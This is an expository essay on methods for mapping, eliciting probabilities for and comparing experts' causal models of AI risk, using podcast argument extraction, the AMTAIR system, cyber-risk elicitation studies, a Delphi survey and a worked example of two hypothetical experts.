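Coding one essay by hand can take hours. Koçak and colleagues used language models to code a whole debate, from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, except two they could not obtain. The episodes came out between April 2018 and March 2026 and typically last two to three hours. Many guests are AI researchers or technology executives.

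Two "worker" models, DeepSeek and Claude, did each task independently. A third, GPT-4.1, compared their answers with the source and produced the final version. The models first summarised what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI. From these summaries, they extracted conclusions, the premises behind each one, and how the premises combine. They labelled every premise by kind and marked whether the speaker had stated it. A separate program checked for structural errors, such as a premise that supported nothing, and sent faulty answers back for correction.

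This produced 1,943 conclusions about AI risk. A typical chain of reasoning had five premises, and 76% of the conclusions depended on at least one premise that the speaker had not stated. The share differed greatly by kind of premise:

| Kind of premise | Share left unstated |
|---|---|
| Value | 42.5% |
| Definition | 39.7% |
| Cause | 32.3% |
| Present fact | 9.1% |
| Forecast | 4.9% |

Values and definitions rank first, as one would expect of premises that seem too obvious to state. But the percentages also depend on how many premises the models listed for each argument, and that number has no natural limit because a reader can always find another assumption. The ranking is therefore probably more reliable than the exact figures.

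Pessimistic conclusions had slightly more premises on average than optimistic ones (5.85 compared with 5.47). But within a topic, optimists and pessimists used much the same mix of kinds of premises. For example, pessimists did not appeal to values more often.

### Root and derivative divergences

Koçak and colleagues then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones on the same topic. The models checked whether one person could hold both conclusions in a pair. If not, they searched for divergences, which are places where the two chains make incompatible claims about the same thing.

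Some divergences exist only because of others. For example, two people may disagree about whether inspectors could detect a large training run, and only for that reason disagree about whether an agreement would last. The disagreement about detection is a root divergence, and the one about the agreement is derivative, because it would disappear if they settled the root. Two speakers can have several root divergences.

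One of the published comparisons is between the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun thinks that people exaggerate the catastrophic risks of AI and can manage them by developing it gradually. Yampolskiy thinks that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligent system. The models found seven divergences and classified three as roots:

- Will superintelligence emerge gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace? (forecast)
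- If some AIs go rogue, can good AIs stop them and make the failure recoverable? (cause)
- Does the historical pattern, in which people find countermeasures to new technologies, apply to risks that allow no second chance? (fact)

They classified the other four as derivatives of the first root. These included whether adding guardrails step by step can ensure safety, and whether making AIs more capable also makes them easier to control. LeCun compares AI to turbojets, which engineers made safer over decades of refinement, while Yampolskiy compares permanent safety to a perpetual motion machine. Both think human extinction would be unacceptable, so their disagreement does not come from a difference in values.

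This is a good guide to what the two should discuss, but the classification is less certain than it looks. In the models, LeCun's premise that AI will emerge gradually is opposed to the premise that AIs will keep improving and eventually modify themselves, but both could be true. Even if Yampolskiy accepted that progress would be gradual, he could still say that no one can keep complex software free of bugs for a century. The disagreement about guardrails would then remain, so it is not clearly derivative. The other two roots both rely on his premise that an existential catastrophe allows no second chance, so they may be a single disagreement. A language model judged what would happen if the speakers settled each root, and only LeCun and Yampolskiy can say whether it was right.

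### Three debates about AI

The models classified the conclusions as contradictory in 82% of the 9,182 pairs about existential risk, 37% of the 2,358 about jobs and 26% of the 1,030 about human relationships. Optimists and pessimists about AI companions are often answering different questions.

Causal premises are common, so some divergences would be causal even if people disagreed at random. Koçak and colleagues therefore calculated a base rate. If 3 of the 10 premises in two chains are causal, the base rate for causal divergences in that pair is 30%. The table shows the actual share of root divergences of each kind, with the average base rate in brackets. (The figure for values in the relationships debate is a share of all divergences.)

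| Kind | Existential risk | Jobs | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | 40.1% (28.6%) | 37.8% (29.0%) | 42.3% (24.0%) |
| Forecast | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 10.7% (12.1%) |
| Present fact | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.9% (34.2%) |
| Value | 11.1% (16.6%) | 6.7% (15.8%) | 33.4% (25.6%) |

In the existential-risk debate, causal divergences were 11.5 percentage points above their base rate, and forecast divergences were 15 points above theirs. The 9,182 pairs reuse only 193 conclusions, so treating the pairs as independent would exaggerate the certainty. Koçak and colleagues allowed for this by resampling the conclusions, which gave 95% intervals of 6.4 to 16.9 points for causes and 11.1 to 19.0 for forecasts. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for either excess.

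Disagreements about jobs are mostly about forecasts, especially whether AI will create new jobs as earlier technologies did. But individual pairs of people can differ from this pattern. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs. The models traced their disagreement to two causal questions, including whether the gains will be widely shared, and two questions about values, including whether a change that helps people on average still calls for urgent action.

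In the relationships debate, Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a company that makes chatbot companions, says they can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman doesn't dispute her measurements but prefers human contact, and a study of loneliness would not change that preference. However, the excess of value divergences in this debate was 7.8 points, with an interval from −4.8 to 20.6, so it could be due to chance. The debate had only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions.

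The low figures for present facts also need caution, because a divergence requires two incompatible claims about the same thing. If one guest cites the safety record of aircraft and another cites a recent cyberattack, the models contain no factual divergence, even if each guest thinks the other's fact is false or irrelevant. The study shows that experts seldom contradict one another's facts, which is weaker than showing that they accept them.

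The models also grouped the causal arguments on each side. In the existential-risk debate, the most common pessimistic argument, made by 12 speakers, was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that leave no place for humans. Ten optimists argued that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. The complete list has 38 optimistic and 32 pessimistic arguments. An interviewer could use it as the list of other experts' factors that B sees near the end of the interview.

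### Do the speakers hold the unstated premises?

To find unstated premises, the models assume that the speaker is coherent and ask what else the speaker would have to believe for the argument to work. Often, several different beliefs would do. Suppose that the models had read only B's public argument about careless rivals. Any of these premises would complete it:

- A year of research would barely improve control methods.
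- Research would improve them, but a careless rival would not use them.
- Research would improve them and rivals would use them, but a careless leader is so dangerous that this would not be enough.

B believes research would barely improve control methods, but we know this only because an interviewer asked. If the models had picked one of the other possible beliefs, A might have spent months looking for ways to make rivals adopt control methods that B does not expect anyone to have. A speaker may also have no belief on the question or hold inconsistent beliefs, and an extraction that assumes coherence will hide both problems.

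Koçak and colleagues had two doctoral students extract chains from 30 of the summaries and then judge the models' chains for the same summaries. In November 2025, 11 of the 109 chains only partly satisfied at least one student. The researchers repeated the check in June 2026 with new model output from the same 30 summaries. Both students fully accepted 196 of the 200 chains, and neither found anything the models had made up.

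This is good evidence that the chains are faithful to the summaries. But language models also wrote the summaries, so the check would miss anything the summaries left out or distorted. More importantly, a premise can be a sensible reading of someone's words even if the person doesn't believe it, and nobody asked the guests whether they believed the premises attributed to them. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that they analyse expressed reasoning, which may differ from the private reasoning behind an opinion.

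They also consider the objection that speakers hide their values, so transcripts never show the real conflict over them. They reply that the models recover unstated values too, and that the adversarial collaboration on existential risk came to the same conclusion. The collaboration's conclusion supports the overall pattern in the existential risk debate, but it doesn't show that any particular supplied premise is correct, and it has no bearing on jobs or relationships.

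Agreement between the models cannot settle the question either. In the existential-risk debate, both workers found the same conflict 74% of the time, and when they did, they agreed on its kind 85% of the time. They therefore agreed on both the conflict and its kind for at most about 63% of the conflicts, before GPT-4.1 made the final decision. Even if they always agreed, they could both be wrong, because models trained on similar text may supply the same plausible premise for the same wrong reason.

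### From an essay to a Bayesian network

In *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, Meyer (2025) tried to automate the probabilities as well. His system, AMTAIR, turns an essay into a Bayesian network. His first attempts failed. According to *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, half the factors were subtly wrong, several arrows pointed backwards, and repeated runs gave different structures. He then divided the work into two stages.

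In the first stage, a language model writes an outline of the argument, with causes indented below their effects:

```
Existential catastrophe
  + Humanity permanently loses power
      + AIs seek power on a large scale
```

A person can correct the outline before any numbers go in. In the second stage, a program lists every probability that the network needs, such as the chance of a catastrophe if humanity loses power and the chance if it doesn't. The language model fills in each one by finding a figure in the text, translating a word like "likely" into a number, or inferring a value. Other software then builds the network and draws it as an interactive diagram.

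Meyer's main example is Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI. AMTAIR produced a network with 23 factors and 29 arrows, which needed more than 100 probabilities, while Carlsmith's chain has only six. The language model must have supplied most of the others, such as a 75% chance that developers deploy a possibly misaligned system when incentives are strong and the AI is not deceiving them. Such figures may be reasonable, but a reader who sees them in "Carlsmith's model" will assume they are his.

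Two people with experience in formal logic independently coded a paper by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen on how near-term AI could add to existential risk, to provide a comparison with human work. They found nearly the same main factors and arrows, but *AMTAIR*, the thesis's chapter on the system, reports that their probabilities differed by as much as 30 percentage points. The paper contains few numbers, and it isn't clear what probability a phrase like "may intensify cyber warfare" implies. When the text gives no probability, it would be better to leave it blank and ask the author.

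This shows how far two people agree with each other, but is little evidence of whether AMTAIR agrees with them. The chapter says the system processed the same paper in under two minutes, compared with four to six hours for each person. However, *Bucknall Case Study*, an appendix to the thesis, discusses only how the system "would" handle the paper. The chapter reports good agreement on Carlsmith's argument but gives no count of matching factors or arrows. Its summary of results lists what a validation "would likely" find, so the system's accuracy remains unmeasured.

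Meyer acknowledges some of the limits in another chapter, *Discussion*, including that extraction gets worse when an author leaves a connection unstated. For example, if an author writes that current methods might achieve alignment but that economic incentives make technical solutions insufficient, the system might record one claim about alignment and another about incentives without connecting them. This is a serious limit for anyone looking for implicit models, because they most need the unstated connections. Meyer recommends expert review and argues that the realistic alternative is usually no formal model.

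### Recomputing the result

AMTAIR's outputs are explicit enough for readers to check, and doing so reveals errors. *Context and Theoretical Foundations* lists Carlsmith's premises in its main text, attributing that list to the MTAIR team's version, and gives another list in its footnotes. The table compares both lists with the figures in Carlsmith's 2021 report.

| Premise | Carlsmith's report | Thesis, main text | Thesis, footnotes |
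|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 80% | 65% |
| 2 | 80% | 95% | 40% |
| 3 | 40% | 40% | 70% |
| 4 | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| 5 | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| 6 | 95% | 65% | 95% |
| Product | 5.1% | 6.4% | 4.5% |
| Total given | about 5% | about 5% | about 5% |

The probabilities in the main-text list multiply to 6.4%, not the stated 5%. Meyer notes that Carlsmith's paper exists in several versions with slightly different estimates, but this can't explain why the total doesn't match the list it comes from. The premises have changed too. Carlsmith's sixth premise is that losing power to AIs would be an existential catastrophe, which is partly a value judgement. The main-text list ends instead with the chance that misaligned power-seeking has catastrophic outcomes, so a reader who disputes the value judgement has no estimate to adjust. Someone who checked only the total would have missed these differences, because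 all three columns end with about 5%.

The network for Carlsmith's argument contains a larger error. The excerpt in *AMTAIR* gives a 20.8% probability that humanity loses power, a 95% probability of catastrophe if it does, and no chance of catastrophe otherwise. These figures imply a 20% chance of catastrophe, but the excerpt gives 5%. The 20.8% seems to belong to an earlier step, because it is exactly the product of the probabilities of Carlsmith's first three premises. The probability that humanity loses power should be the product of the first five, 5.4%.

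A practice example about rain, a sprinkler and wet grass has a similar problem. The chance of rain is 20%, and the sprinkler runs 1% of the time when it rains and 40% of the time when it doesn't. It therefore runs $0.2 \times 0.01 + 0.8 \times 0.4 = 32.2\%$ of the time. The extracted table gives 32.2% for wet grass and 44.8% for the sprinkler. The correct figure for wet grass is about 45%, so the table has the two labels switched. The chapter presents it as a good sign that all the probabilities sum to one, but they would do so with the labels either way round.

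Errors like these can affect policy advice. The chapter estimates that mandatory safety certification would reduce the risk from about 5% to 1.2%. The calculation starts from a 70% chance that developers deploy a misaligned system. The chapter attributes this figure to Carlsmith's original model, but his six premises don't include it.

Some of these slips may be Meyer's own and not the language model's. Either way, someone should recompute every result from the probabilities it depends on and trace every probability and arrow to a sentence in the source. The coder should mark any entry without such a sentence as supplied. This takes a few minutes for a chain of six premises, but it could take a day for a network with more than 100 probabilities, which uses up much of the time that automation saved.

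### Checking with the author

None of this shows whether an author or speaker holds a supplied premise. To find out, a researcher could show each person the premise that a model supplied for them, mixed with alternatives that would complete the argument equally well. For B, the options would be the three premises about research and rivals. The alternatives are needed because people tend to accept any reasonable statement that supports their own conclusion. With three options, a model that guessed at random would match the person's choice a third of the time, so a model that did much better would be recovering some of what people actually assume.

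An easier test doesn't require the experts' cooperation. Some podcast guests appeared more than once, so a researcher could extract the unstated premises from a guest's early interview and check whether the guest states or denies them in a later one, as Amodei did in his sequel. The test would cover only the premises that come up again, and some guests will have changed their minds between interviews.

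If the expert agrees to an interview, the interviewer can show her the extracted map after the open questions. She can then go through the supplied premises one by one and strike out the ones she doesn't believe.

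## Putting probabilities on the model

The graph for A and B shows one way a slowdown could reduce the risk of catastrophe and one way it could increase that risk. The arrows don't show which effect is larger, so A and B need numbers. Many other models don't need them. If every path from a decision to an outcome has the same sign, the signs alone show which way the decision pushes the outcome. A graph without numbers is also enough for someone who only wants to find missing factors or choose what to research next. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* argues that building a model clarifies assumptions and exposes gaps in the evidence before anyone adds a number.

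Even when numbers help, how good they need to be depends on their use. A rough estimate may be enough to rank two policies, but a regulator enforcing a risk limit needs a cautious upper estimate.

### Asking for the probabilities

An expert can't give a meaningful probability for "control methods are adequate" until she knows what would count as adequate. The interviewer should define each factor so that someone can later check whether it happened. For control methods, the definition might be that outside testers spend a month trying to get the leading developer's newest model past its controls, and fail. For the careless rival, it might be that the developer with the most capable model lets no outsiders test it before release. Definitions like these always leave something out, since a model could pass a month of tests and still be dangerous. If the expert thinks a definition leaves out a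 lot, the interviewer should change it before asking for numbers.

The questions should then follow the arrows, one combination of causes at a time. For example, the interviewer should ask how likely a catastrophe is if a careless rival leads and control methods are adequate, and then how likely it is if the methods are inadequate. If the question mentions only the rival, each expert will make a different assumption about the control methods, which also affect the answer.

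For each probability, the interviewer asks for the lowest and highest plausible values before the best guess. People who name a best guess first tend to stay close to it, which makes their ranges too narrow. The interviewer should also ask how confident the expert is that the range contains the right value, because an expert who is 60% sure of a range of 50% to 80% sees a much greater chance that the right value is outside it than one who is 90% sure.

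### The numbers for A and B

A and B turn out to agree about how dangerous each situation would be. (Their best guesses are invented, like everything else about them.)

| Control methods | Who leads | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate | A careful developer | 2% |
| Adequate | A less careful rival | 6% |
| Inadequate | A careful developer | 20% |
| Inadequate | A less careful rival | 30% |

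They also agree that, without a slowdown, there is a 50% chance that control methods are adequate and a 20% chance that a less careful rival leads. With a slowdown, A raises these figures to 70% and 30%, while B raises them to 55% and 60%. B's increase from 50% to 55% is the small effect on control methods that B insisted on when the interviewer read the map back.

The graph has no arrow between control methods ($M$) and the rival ($G$), so the probability of each combination is the product of the two separate probabilities. Each line below adds up the four rows of the table in order:

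$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{No slowdown:}\quad & 0.5(0.8)(0.02) + 0.5(0.2)(0.06) + 0.5(0.8)(0.20) + 0.5(0.2)(0.30) = 0.124\\
\text{A, slowdown:}\quad & 0.7(0.7)(0.02) + 0.7(0.3)(0.06) + 0.3(0.7)(0.20) + 0.3(0.3)(0.30) \approx 0.091\\
\text{B, slowdown:}\quad & 0.55(0.4)(0.02) + 0.55(0.6)(0.06) + 0.45(0.4)(0.20) + 0.45(0.6)(0.30) \approx 0.141
\end{aligned}
$$

Both experts therefore put the risk at 12.4% without a slowdown. A thinks a slowdown would reduce it to 9.1%, and B thinks it would increase it to 14.1%.

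The interviewer should now check that each expert accepts the overall probability as well as the estimates that produced it. If B had always felt that a slowdown would double the risk, but B's estimates raise it only from 12.4% to 14.1%, then either the feeling was exaggerated or the graph leaves out something that worries B. The interviewer can also ask a question that reasons from effect to cause: "Suppose there was a slowdown and then a catastrophe. How likely is it that a careless rival was in the lead?" B's numbers imply 71% and A's imply 43%. An expert who finds the implied figure absurd should revise one of the inputs.

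### When there are too many combinations

The table for catastrophe has only four rows, but each additional yes-or-no cause would double the number of rows. A factor with $n$ such causes needs $2^n$ probabilities, and an expert filling in a very long table will stop thinking about each row well before the end.

A common shortcut is the noisy-OR. It assumes that each cause, when present, has its own chance $p_i$ of producing the effect, and that the causes act independently. There is also a small chance $p_0$ that the effect happens without any of them. The effect is absent only if every one of these fails to produce it, so

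$$P(\text{effect}) = 1 - (1 - p_0)\prod_{i\ \text{present}} (1 - p_i).$$

The expert now has to give only $n + 1$ numbers, which for ten causes means 11 instead of 1,024.

The shortcut fails when causes make each other worse, and A and B's table is an example. Take inadequate control methods and a careless rival as the two causes. The 2% in the first row is $p_0$. To reproduce the 20% for inadequate methods alone, their $p_i$ has to be 18.4%, and to reproduce the 6% for a careless rival alone, the rival's has to be 4.1%. The formula then gives

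$$1 - 0.98 \times 0.816 \times 0.959 \approx 23.3\%$$

for both together, whereas A and B said 30%. They think a careless rival is especially dangerous when nobody has good control methods. Using 23.3%, B's estimates become 11.7% without a slowdown and 12.3% with one. The shortcut would thus remove about two-thirds of the increase in risk on which B's case depends. Before relying on a noisy-OR, an interviewer should ask about at least one combination directly and compare.

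### A group protocol

Experts often know things that would change one another's estimates, so A and B could also exchange reasons. The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) gives them a structured way to do this. It is a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer alone, see the group's answers and reasons, and answer again. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends it for AI, noting that the nuclear industry also relies on expert elicitation.

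SaferAI, an organisation that studies how to manage AI risk, first tried the protocol on a single step of a cyberattack, in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025). *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes how SaferAI then used the protocol for a complete model of a ransomware attack on a small company. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached for this model took part.

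1. **Investigate.** Each expert worked alone. For every factor in the model, such as the chance that attackers get into the company's network, the expert imagined that the attackers had an AI capable of solving a particular benchmark task. The expert then gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, a level of confidence in that range, and reasons. The model had ten factors and each benchmark had five tasks, so this meant 50 sets of estimates.
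2. **Discuss.** The experts met online and went through one another's estimates and reasons. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, led the discussion.
3. **Estimate.** Each expert answered again, alone.
4. **Aggregate.** The researchers fitted a probability distribution to each answer and combined the experts by drawing random values from the distributions many times. In each draw, they took all the factors from the same expert, which preserved each person's combination of beliefs.

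The protocol's designers say that letting experts state their own confidence reduces bias. The ransomware study can't show whether this made the estimates more accurate, because nobody knows the right answers. Murray and colleagues could only check whether experts gave wider ranges when they were far from the group's average, as one would hope. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts and averaged 0.38, so some were apparently much too sure of unusual views. But this test uses the group's average as the standard, and the whole group could be wrong.

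The answers also contained likely mistakes. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the estimate for attackers without AI, apparently ignoring that baseline. Another gave the same figure for every benchmark task, however difficult. An interviewer can catch such mistakes only by looking at individual answers before combining them.

Cybersecurity experts have decades of recorded attacks to reason from. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that biological attacks have no comparable database, so experts on them have to rely more on imagining events that have never happened. It recommends training in calibration (matching stated confidence to how often one is right) and panels that include specialists in both weapons and defence. Forecasting a slowdown is closer to the biological case, because leading developers have never agreed to one.

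A and B should exchange reasons and revise their numbers, but they should skip the last step of IDEA, which is to average the estimates, and keep two separate models. The average of 9.1% and 14.1% is 11.6%, which is below 12.4%. A reader who saw only the average would conclude that the experts expect a slowdown to help a little, when they disagree about whether it helps at all.

### Models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

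The ransomware model is one of nine that Murray and colleagues built. Others cover phishing by amateurs, infrastructure disruption, and espionage by the most capable states. Each model estimates yearly damage by multiplying four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. If AI increased each quantity by 20%, the total would roughly double, because $1.2^4 \approx 2.07$.

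The researchers broke the chance of success into a chain of steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do. To save effort, they did not ask the human experts about factors that already had at least an 85% probability without AI. They represented each model as a Bayesian network that includes the AI's benchmark scores. The scores help account for dependence between steps, because an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it.

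In seven of the nine models, expected damage was higher when attackers had the best AI of late 2025 than when they had no AI. None of the four quantities explained most of the increase across all the models. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and AI has improved a lot since they made their estimates.

Another reason for caution is that human experts estimated AI's effect for only the ransomware model. For the other eight, the researchers prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different security experts. When they also tested this method on the ransomware model, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Because the risk model multiplies these quantities together, the human estimates implied a much larger increase in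 total risk than Claude's did, in places more than ten times as large.

In the two remaining models, AI seemed to reduce the damage. Part of the explanation the language model gave was that AI tools of the time would get in the way of skilled attackers. But the drop also came from the way it stated its ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than those for attackers without AI. The researchers calculated the mean of each quantity as

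$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the ends of the fitted distribution and $m$ is the most likely value. Suppose that an attack without AI most likely does $2 million of damage, but could do anything from $1 million to $21 million. The mean is $5 million. Suppose that an attack with AI most likely does $3 million, with a range of $2 million to $4 million. The mean is now $3 million, so AI appears to reduce the damage by 40% even though the most likely value went up by half. An interviewer who asks only for best guesses would miss the rare, very costly attacks altogether, and one who asks for ranges has to make sure they mean the same thing each time.

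It is also unclear whether estimating so many parts gives a better total than asking the experts for the total damage directly. If AI makes an attack more profitable, more criminals will try it, and companies will then spend more on defence. An expert estimating the total might account for both effects, but the nine models hold defences constant, so they leave out the increased spending on defence. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes Bayesian networks that regulators could update as they observe real attacks, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that this design includes defences as factors.

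Still, a direct estimate would not show where the risk comes from. Murray and colleagues hope that publishing every number will let critics say exactly which one they reject, and this seems the best argument for their approach so far.

### What a survey of conclusions leaves out

In most surveys, experts estimate only the total. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example. It reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 AI experts from 37 countries, run between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 kinds of risk, and each expert rated the severity only of those in their own area. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion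 in losses.

They did this for two scenarios. In the first, organisations and governments carry on as they are. In the second, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks. After each of the first two rounds, the experts saw the distribution of answers and one another's anonymous comments, and could then revise their answers. In total, 214 experts completed all three rounds.

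| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. Five stayed above 10% with pragmatic efforts, and none fell below 5%. The experts thought that AI users and the public were most vulnerable, and that governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose AI were most responsible for acting.

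These are useful data on how worried specialists are, though people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Saeri and colleagues add that specialists tend to assign higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than good general forecasters do.

But we can learn little about causes from the ratings. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have imagined different routes to the same catastrophe. They deliberately kept the description of pragmatic efforts short, so experts may also have imagined different policies, such as a slowdown or better cybersecurity. The risk from competition fell by about 10 points, which could mean that experts think competition is easy to address, that efforts are already under way, or that a high figure has more room to fall.

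The ratings can't be added up either. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be $1 - 0.9^{18}$, or 85%. If they always happened together, it would be 10%. The study did not cover how the risks are connected, and some of them probably are. For instance, competition between developers is listed as a separate risk, but it could also lead somebody to release an AI with dangerous capabilities.

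A survey like this would have missed the disagreement between A and B, because both would have answered 12.4% when asked about business as usual. A question about a slowdown would have shown that they disagree, but not that they disagree because of what they expect from researchers and rivals. The experts' written comments in the Delphi study may contain many such reasons. The data are public, so somebody could extract causal claims from the comments and then ask the experts whether they accept them.

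### Should ignorance be a probability?

All of these methods assume that a probability can express an expert's uncertainty. Lohn (2026) disputes this in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Lohn argues that probability works well for randomness but badly for ignorance, and that most of our uncertainty about AI catastrophes is ignorance.

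Lohn uses the example of a six-sided die. You have seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank, and want to estimate how likely the next roll is to show a star.

- You know of one star among six sides, so the evidence supports a star to degree 1/6. Lohn calls this *belief*.
- Only two sides are certainly not stars, so a star is possible on the other four. This gives a *plausibility* of 4/6.
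- If you assume that the hidden sides are like the ones you have seen, the *probability* is 1/3.

The gap between belief and plausibility is the share of the die you know nothing about. If you saw every side, all three numbers would be equal.

Lohn suggests that AI experts divide their confidence into three parts that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen ($C$), certainty that it won't ($N$), and ignorance ($I$). Belief is $C$, plausibility is $C + I$, and probability is $C/(C+N)$. An expert with values of 0.25, 0.75 and 0 gives a probability of 25%, and so does one with 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, even though the first claims to know a great deal and the second has almost no evidence either way. A government might reasonably respond to the first by preparing for a catastrophe and to the second by paying for research.

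The alternative also has problems, several of which Lohn admits. Different rules for combining experts' judgments can give very different answers. If one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe, another is 20% certain, and both assign the rest to certainty that it won't happen, one popular rule gives a plausibility of 4.2% and another gives 32%. People also have less practice with these quantities than with probabilities. And when ignorance is high, the implied probability is very unstable. If the second expert in the earlier example raised $C$ from 0.001 to 0.003, the probability would jump from 25% to 50%.

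A more basic defence of rough numbers is that somebody has to decide. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which Lohn co-wrote, says that a risk model is meant to support reasonable decisions under uncertainty, and that combining several weak sources may at least give the right order of magnitude. Belief and plausibility often leave the decision open. Suppose A's 70% for control methods after a slowdown comes from 0.35 in favour, 0.15 against and 0.5 ignorance. If we treat belief and plausibility as the lowest and highest reasonable probabilities (which Lohn warns is not always valid), the chance that control methods are adequate ranges from 35% to 85%. With A's other numbers unchanged, the risk of catastrophe after a slowdown then ranges from 16.1% to 6.2%. Without a slowdown, the risk is 12.4%, so A can't tell from this range whether to slow down. To give advice, A has to choose a figure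 in the range or adopt a rule such as assuming the worst.

This reply is right about decisions, but it also supports Lohn's point. A's advice depends on how A fills in the half of the picture that has no evidence, and the 70% figure doesn't show this. Lohn proposes asking two questions in addition to asking for a probability: how strong is the evidence that this will happen, and how strong is the evidence that it won't? They take a minute to ask, and an interviewer could ask A and B both questions about the four probabilities that a slowdown would change.

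## Comparing two models and finding the cruxes

A and B both put the risk of catastrophe at 12.4% if developers carry on as usual, but if developers slow down for a year, A puts it at 9.1% and B at 14.1%. Their models have the same arrows and differ in only two numbers, so they can calculate how much each number contributes to the disagreement. Most pairs of experts would first have to make their models comparable.

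### Lining up the models

The interviewer should first check that A and B define their terms the same way. They can exchange probabilities for "control methods are adequate" only if both mean that outside testers spent a month trying to get past the controls and failed. If A had meant a lower standard, such as the model refusing dangerous requests, A's 70% and B's 55% could both be right. When the definitions differ, the interviewer picks one and asks both experts for new estimates.

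Next, the interviewer marks every factor that only one model contains. Suppose A's map had included public trust in AI developers and B's had not. B may think that trust makes no difference, may have counted it as part of another factor, or may never have thought of it. If B thinks trust makes no difference, the interviewer adds it to B's model with the same probability of catastrophe whether it is high or low, which gives A a specific claim to challenge. If B had never thought of it, B should estimate its effect before the comparison.

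### Swap tests

A swap test puts one expert's value for a single belief into the other expert's model to see how much the conclusion changes. The table shows the four combinations of A's and B's estimates for a world with a slowdown.

| Whose estimates | Control methods adequate | Careless rival leads | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's | 55% | 60% | 14.1% |
| A's for control methods, B's for rivals | 70% | 60% | 10.9% |
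| B's for control methods, A's for rivals | 55% | 30% | 12.1% |
| A's | 70% | 30% | 9.1% |

Replacing either of B's assumptions with A's brings B's risk estimate below 12.4%, which would reverse B's conclusion. A's view of control methods lowers the estimate by 3.2 percentage points, while A's view of rivals lowers it by 2.0. The larger crux is therefore how much a year of safety work reduces risk, even though A and B argue in public about rivals.

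Their disagreement about control methods affects the result more than their disagreement about rivals, even though their estimates differ by only 15 points for control methods and by 30 for rivals. In B's model, each extra point of confidence in control methods lowers the risk by about 0.22 points, while each point off the chance of a careless rival lowers it by about 0.07. Experts who compared only their inputs would choose to discuss rivals, the less important disagreement.

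The effects of the two swaps add up to slightly more than the full 5.0-point gap, because a careless rival adds less risk when control methods are good. Each belief's contribution therefore depends on which one the interviewer swaps first. The order hardly matters here, since control methods account for about 3 points either way. It could matter a lot in a larger model, so the interviewer should try several orders.

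A's position is harder to overturn than B's, which has two cruxes. If A accepted B's view of rivals, A's risk under a slowdown would be 10.9%. If A accepted B's view of control methods instead, it would be 12.1%. Both are still below 12.4%, so A has no cruxes and would have to give up both beliefs before changing sides.

That changes once the experts weigh the downsides of a year's delay. Suppose each would accept a slowdown only if it cut the risk by at least one percentage point. If A adopted B's view of control methods, A would expect a cut of just 0.3 points and would now oppose the slowdown. If A instead adopted B's view of rivals, A would expect a cut of 1.5 points and still support it. B would switch to supporting the slowdown after accepting A's view of control methods, but not after accepting A's view of rivals. Control methods are now the only crux for both experts.

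Chains of probabilities are even easier to compare, because the total is the product of the probabilities of the premises. Reviewers of Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI gave their own figures for his six premises, so readers can divide one reviewer's figure by another's at each step. A hypothetical critic might agree with Carlsmith except on how hard it is to build systems that don't seek power (90% instead of 40%) and on whether the damage grows until humanity loses control (80% instead of 40%). The critic's total would be 23%, about 4.5 times Carlsmith's 5.1%. The first disagreement contributes a factor of 2.25 and the second a factor of 2, regardless of which figure is changed first.

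### Double crux

Double crux is a way for two people to look for a shared crux in conversation. The Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit that runs workshops on reasoning, developed it. The two people first agree on a clear statement that one accepts and the other rejects. Each then asks which of their own beliefs, if false, would change their mind about the statement. They compare answers until they find a belief they disagree about and on which both their views of the statement depend. They discuss that belief instead of the original statement, and repeat the search if they get stuck.

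A and B might end up discussing whether a year of research would produce control methods that survive the month of testing. This is a better topic than the slowdown itself, because they could look at what researchers have achieved in other years. With this method, each person also looks for weak points in their own position, which debaters rarely do.

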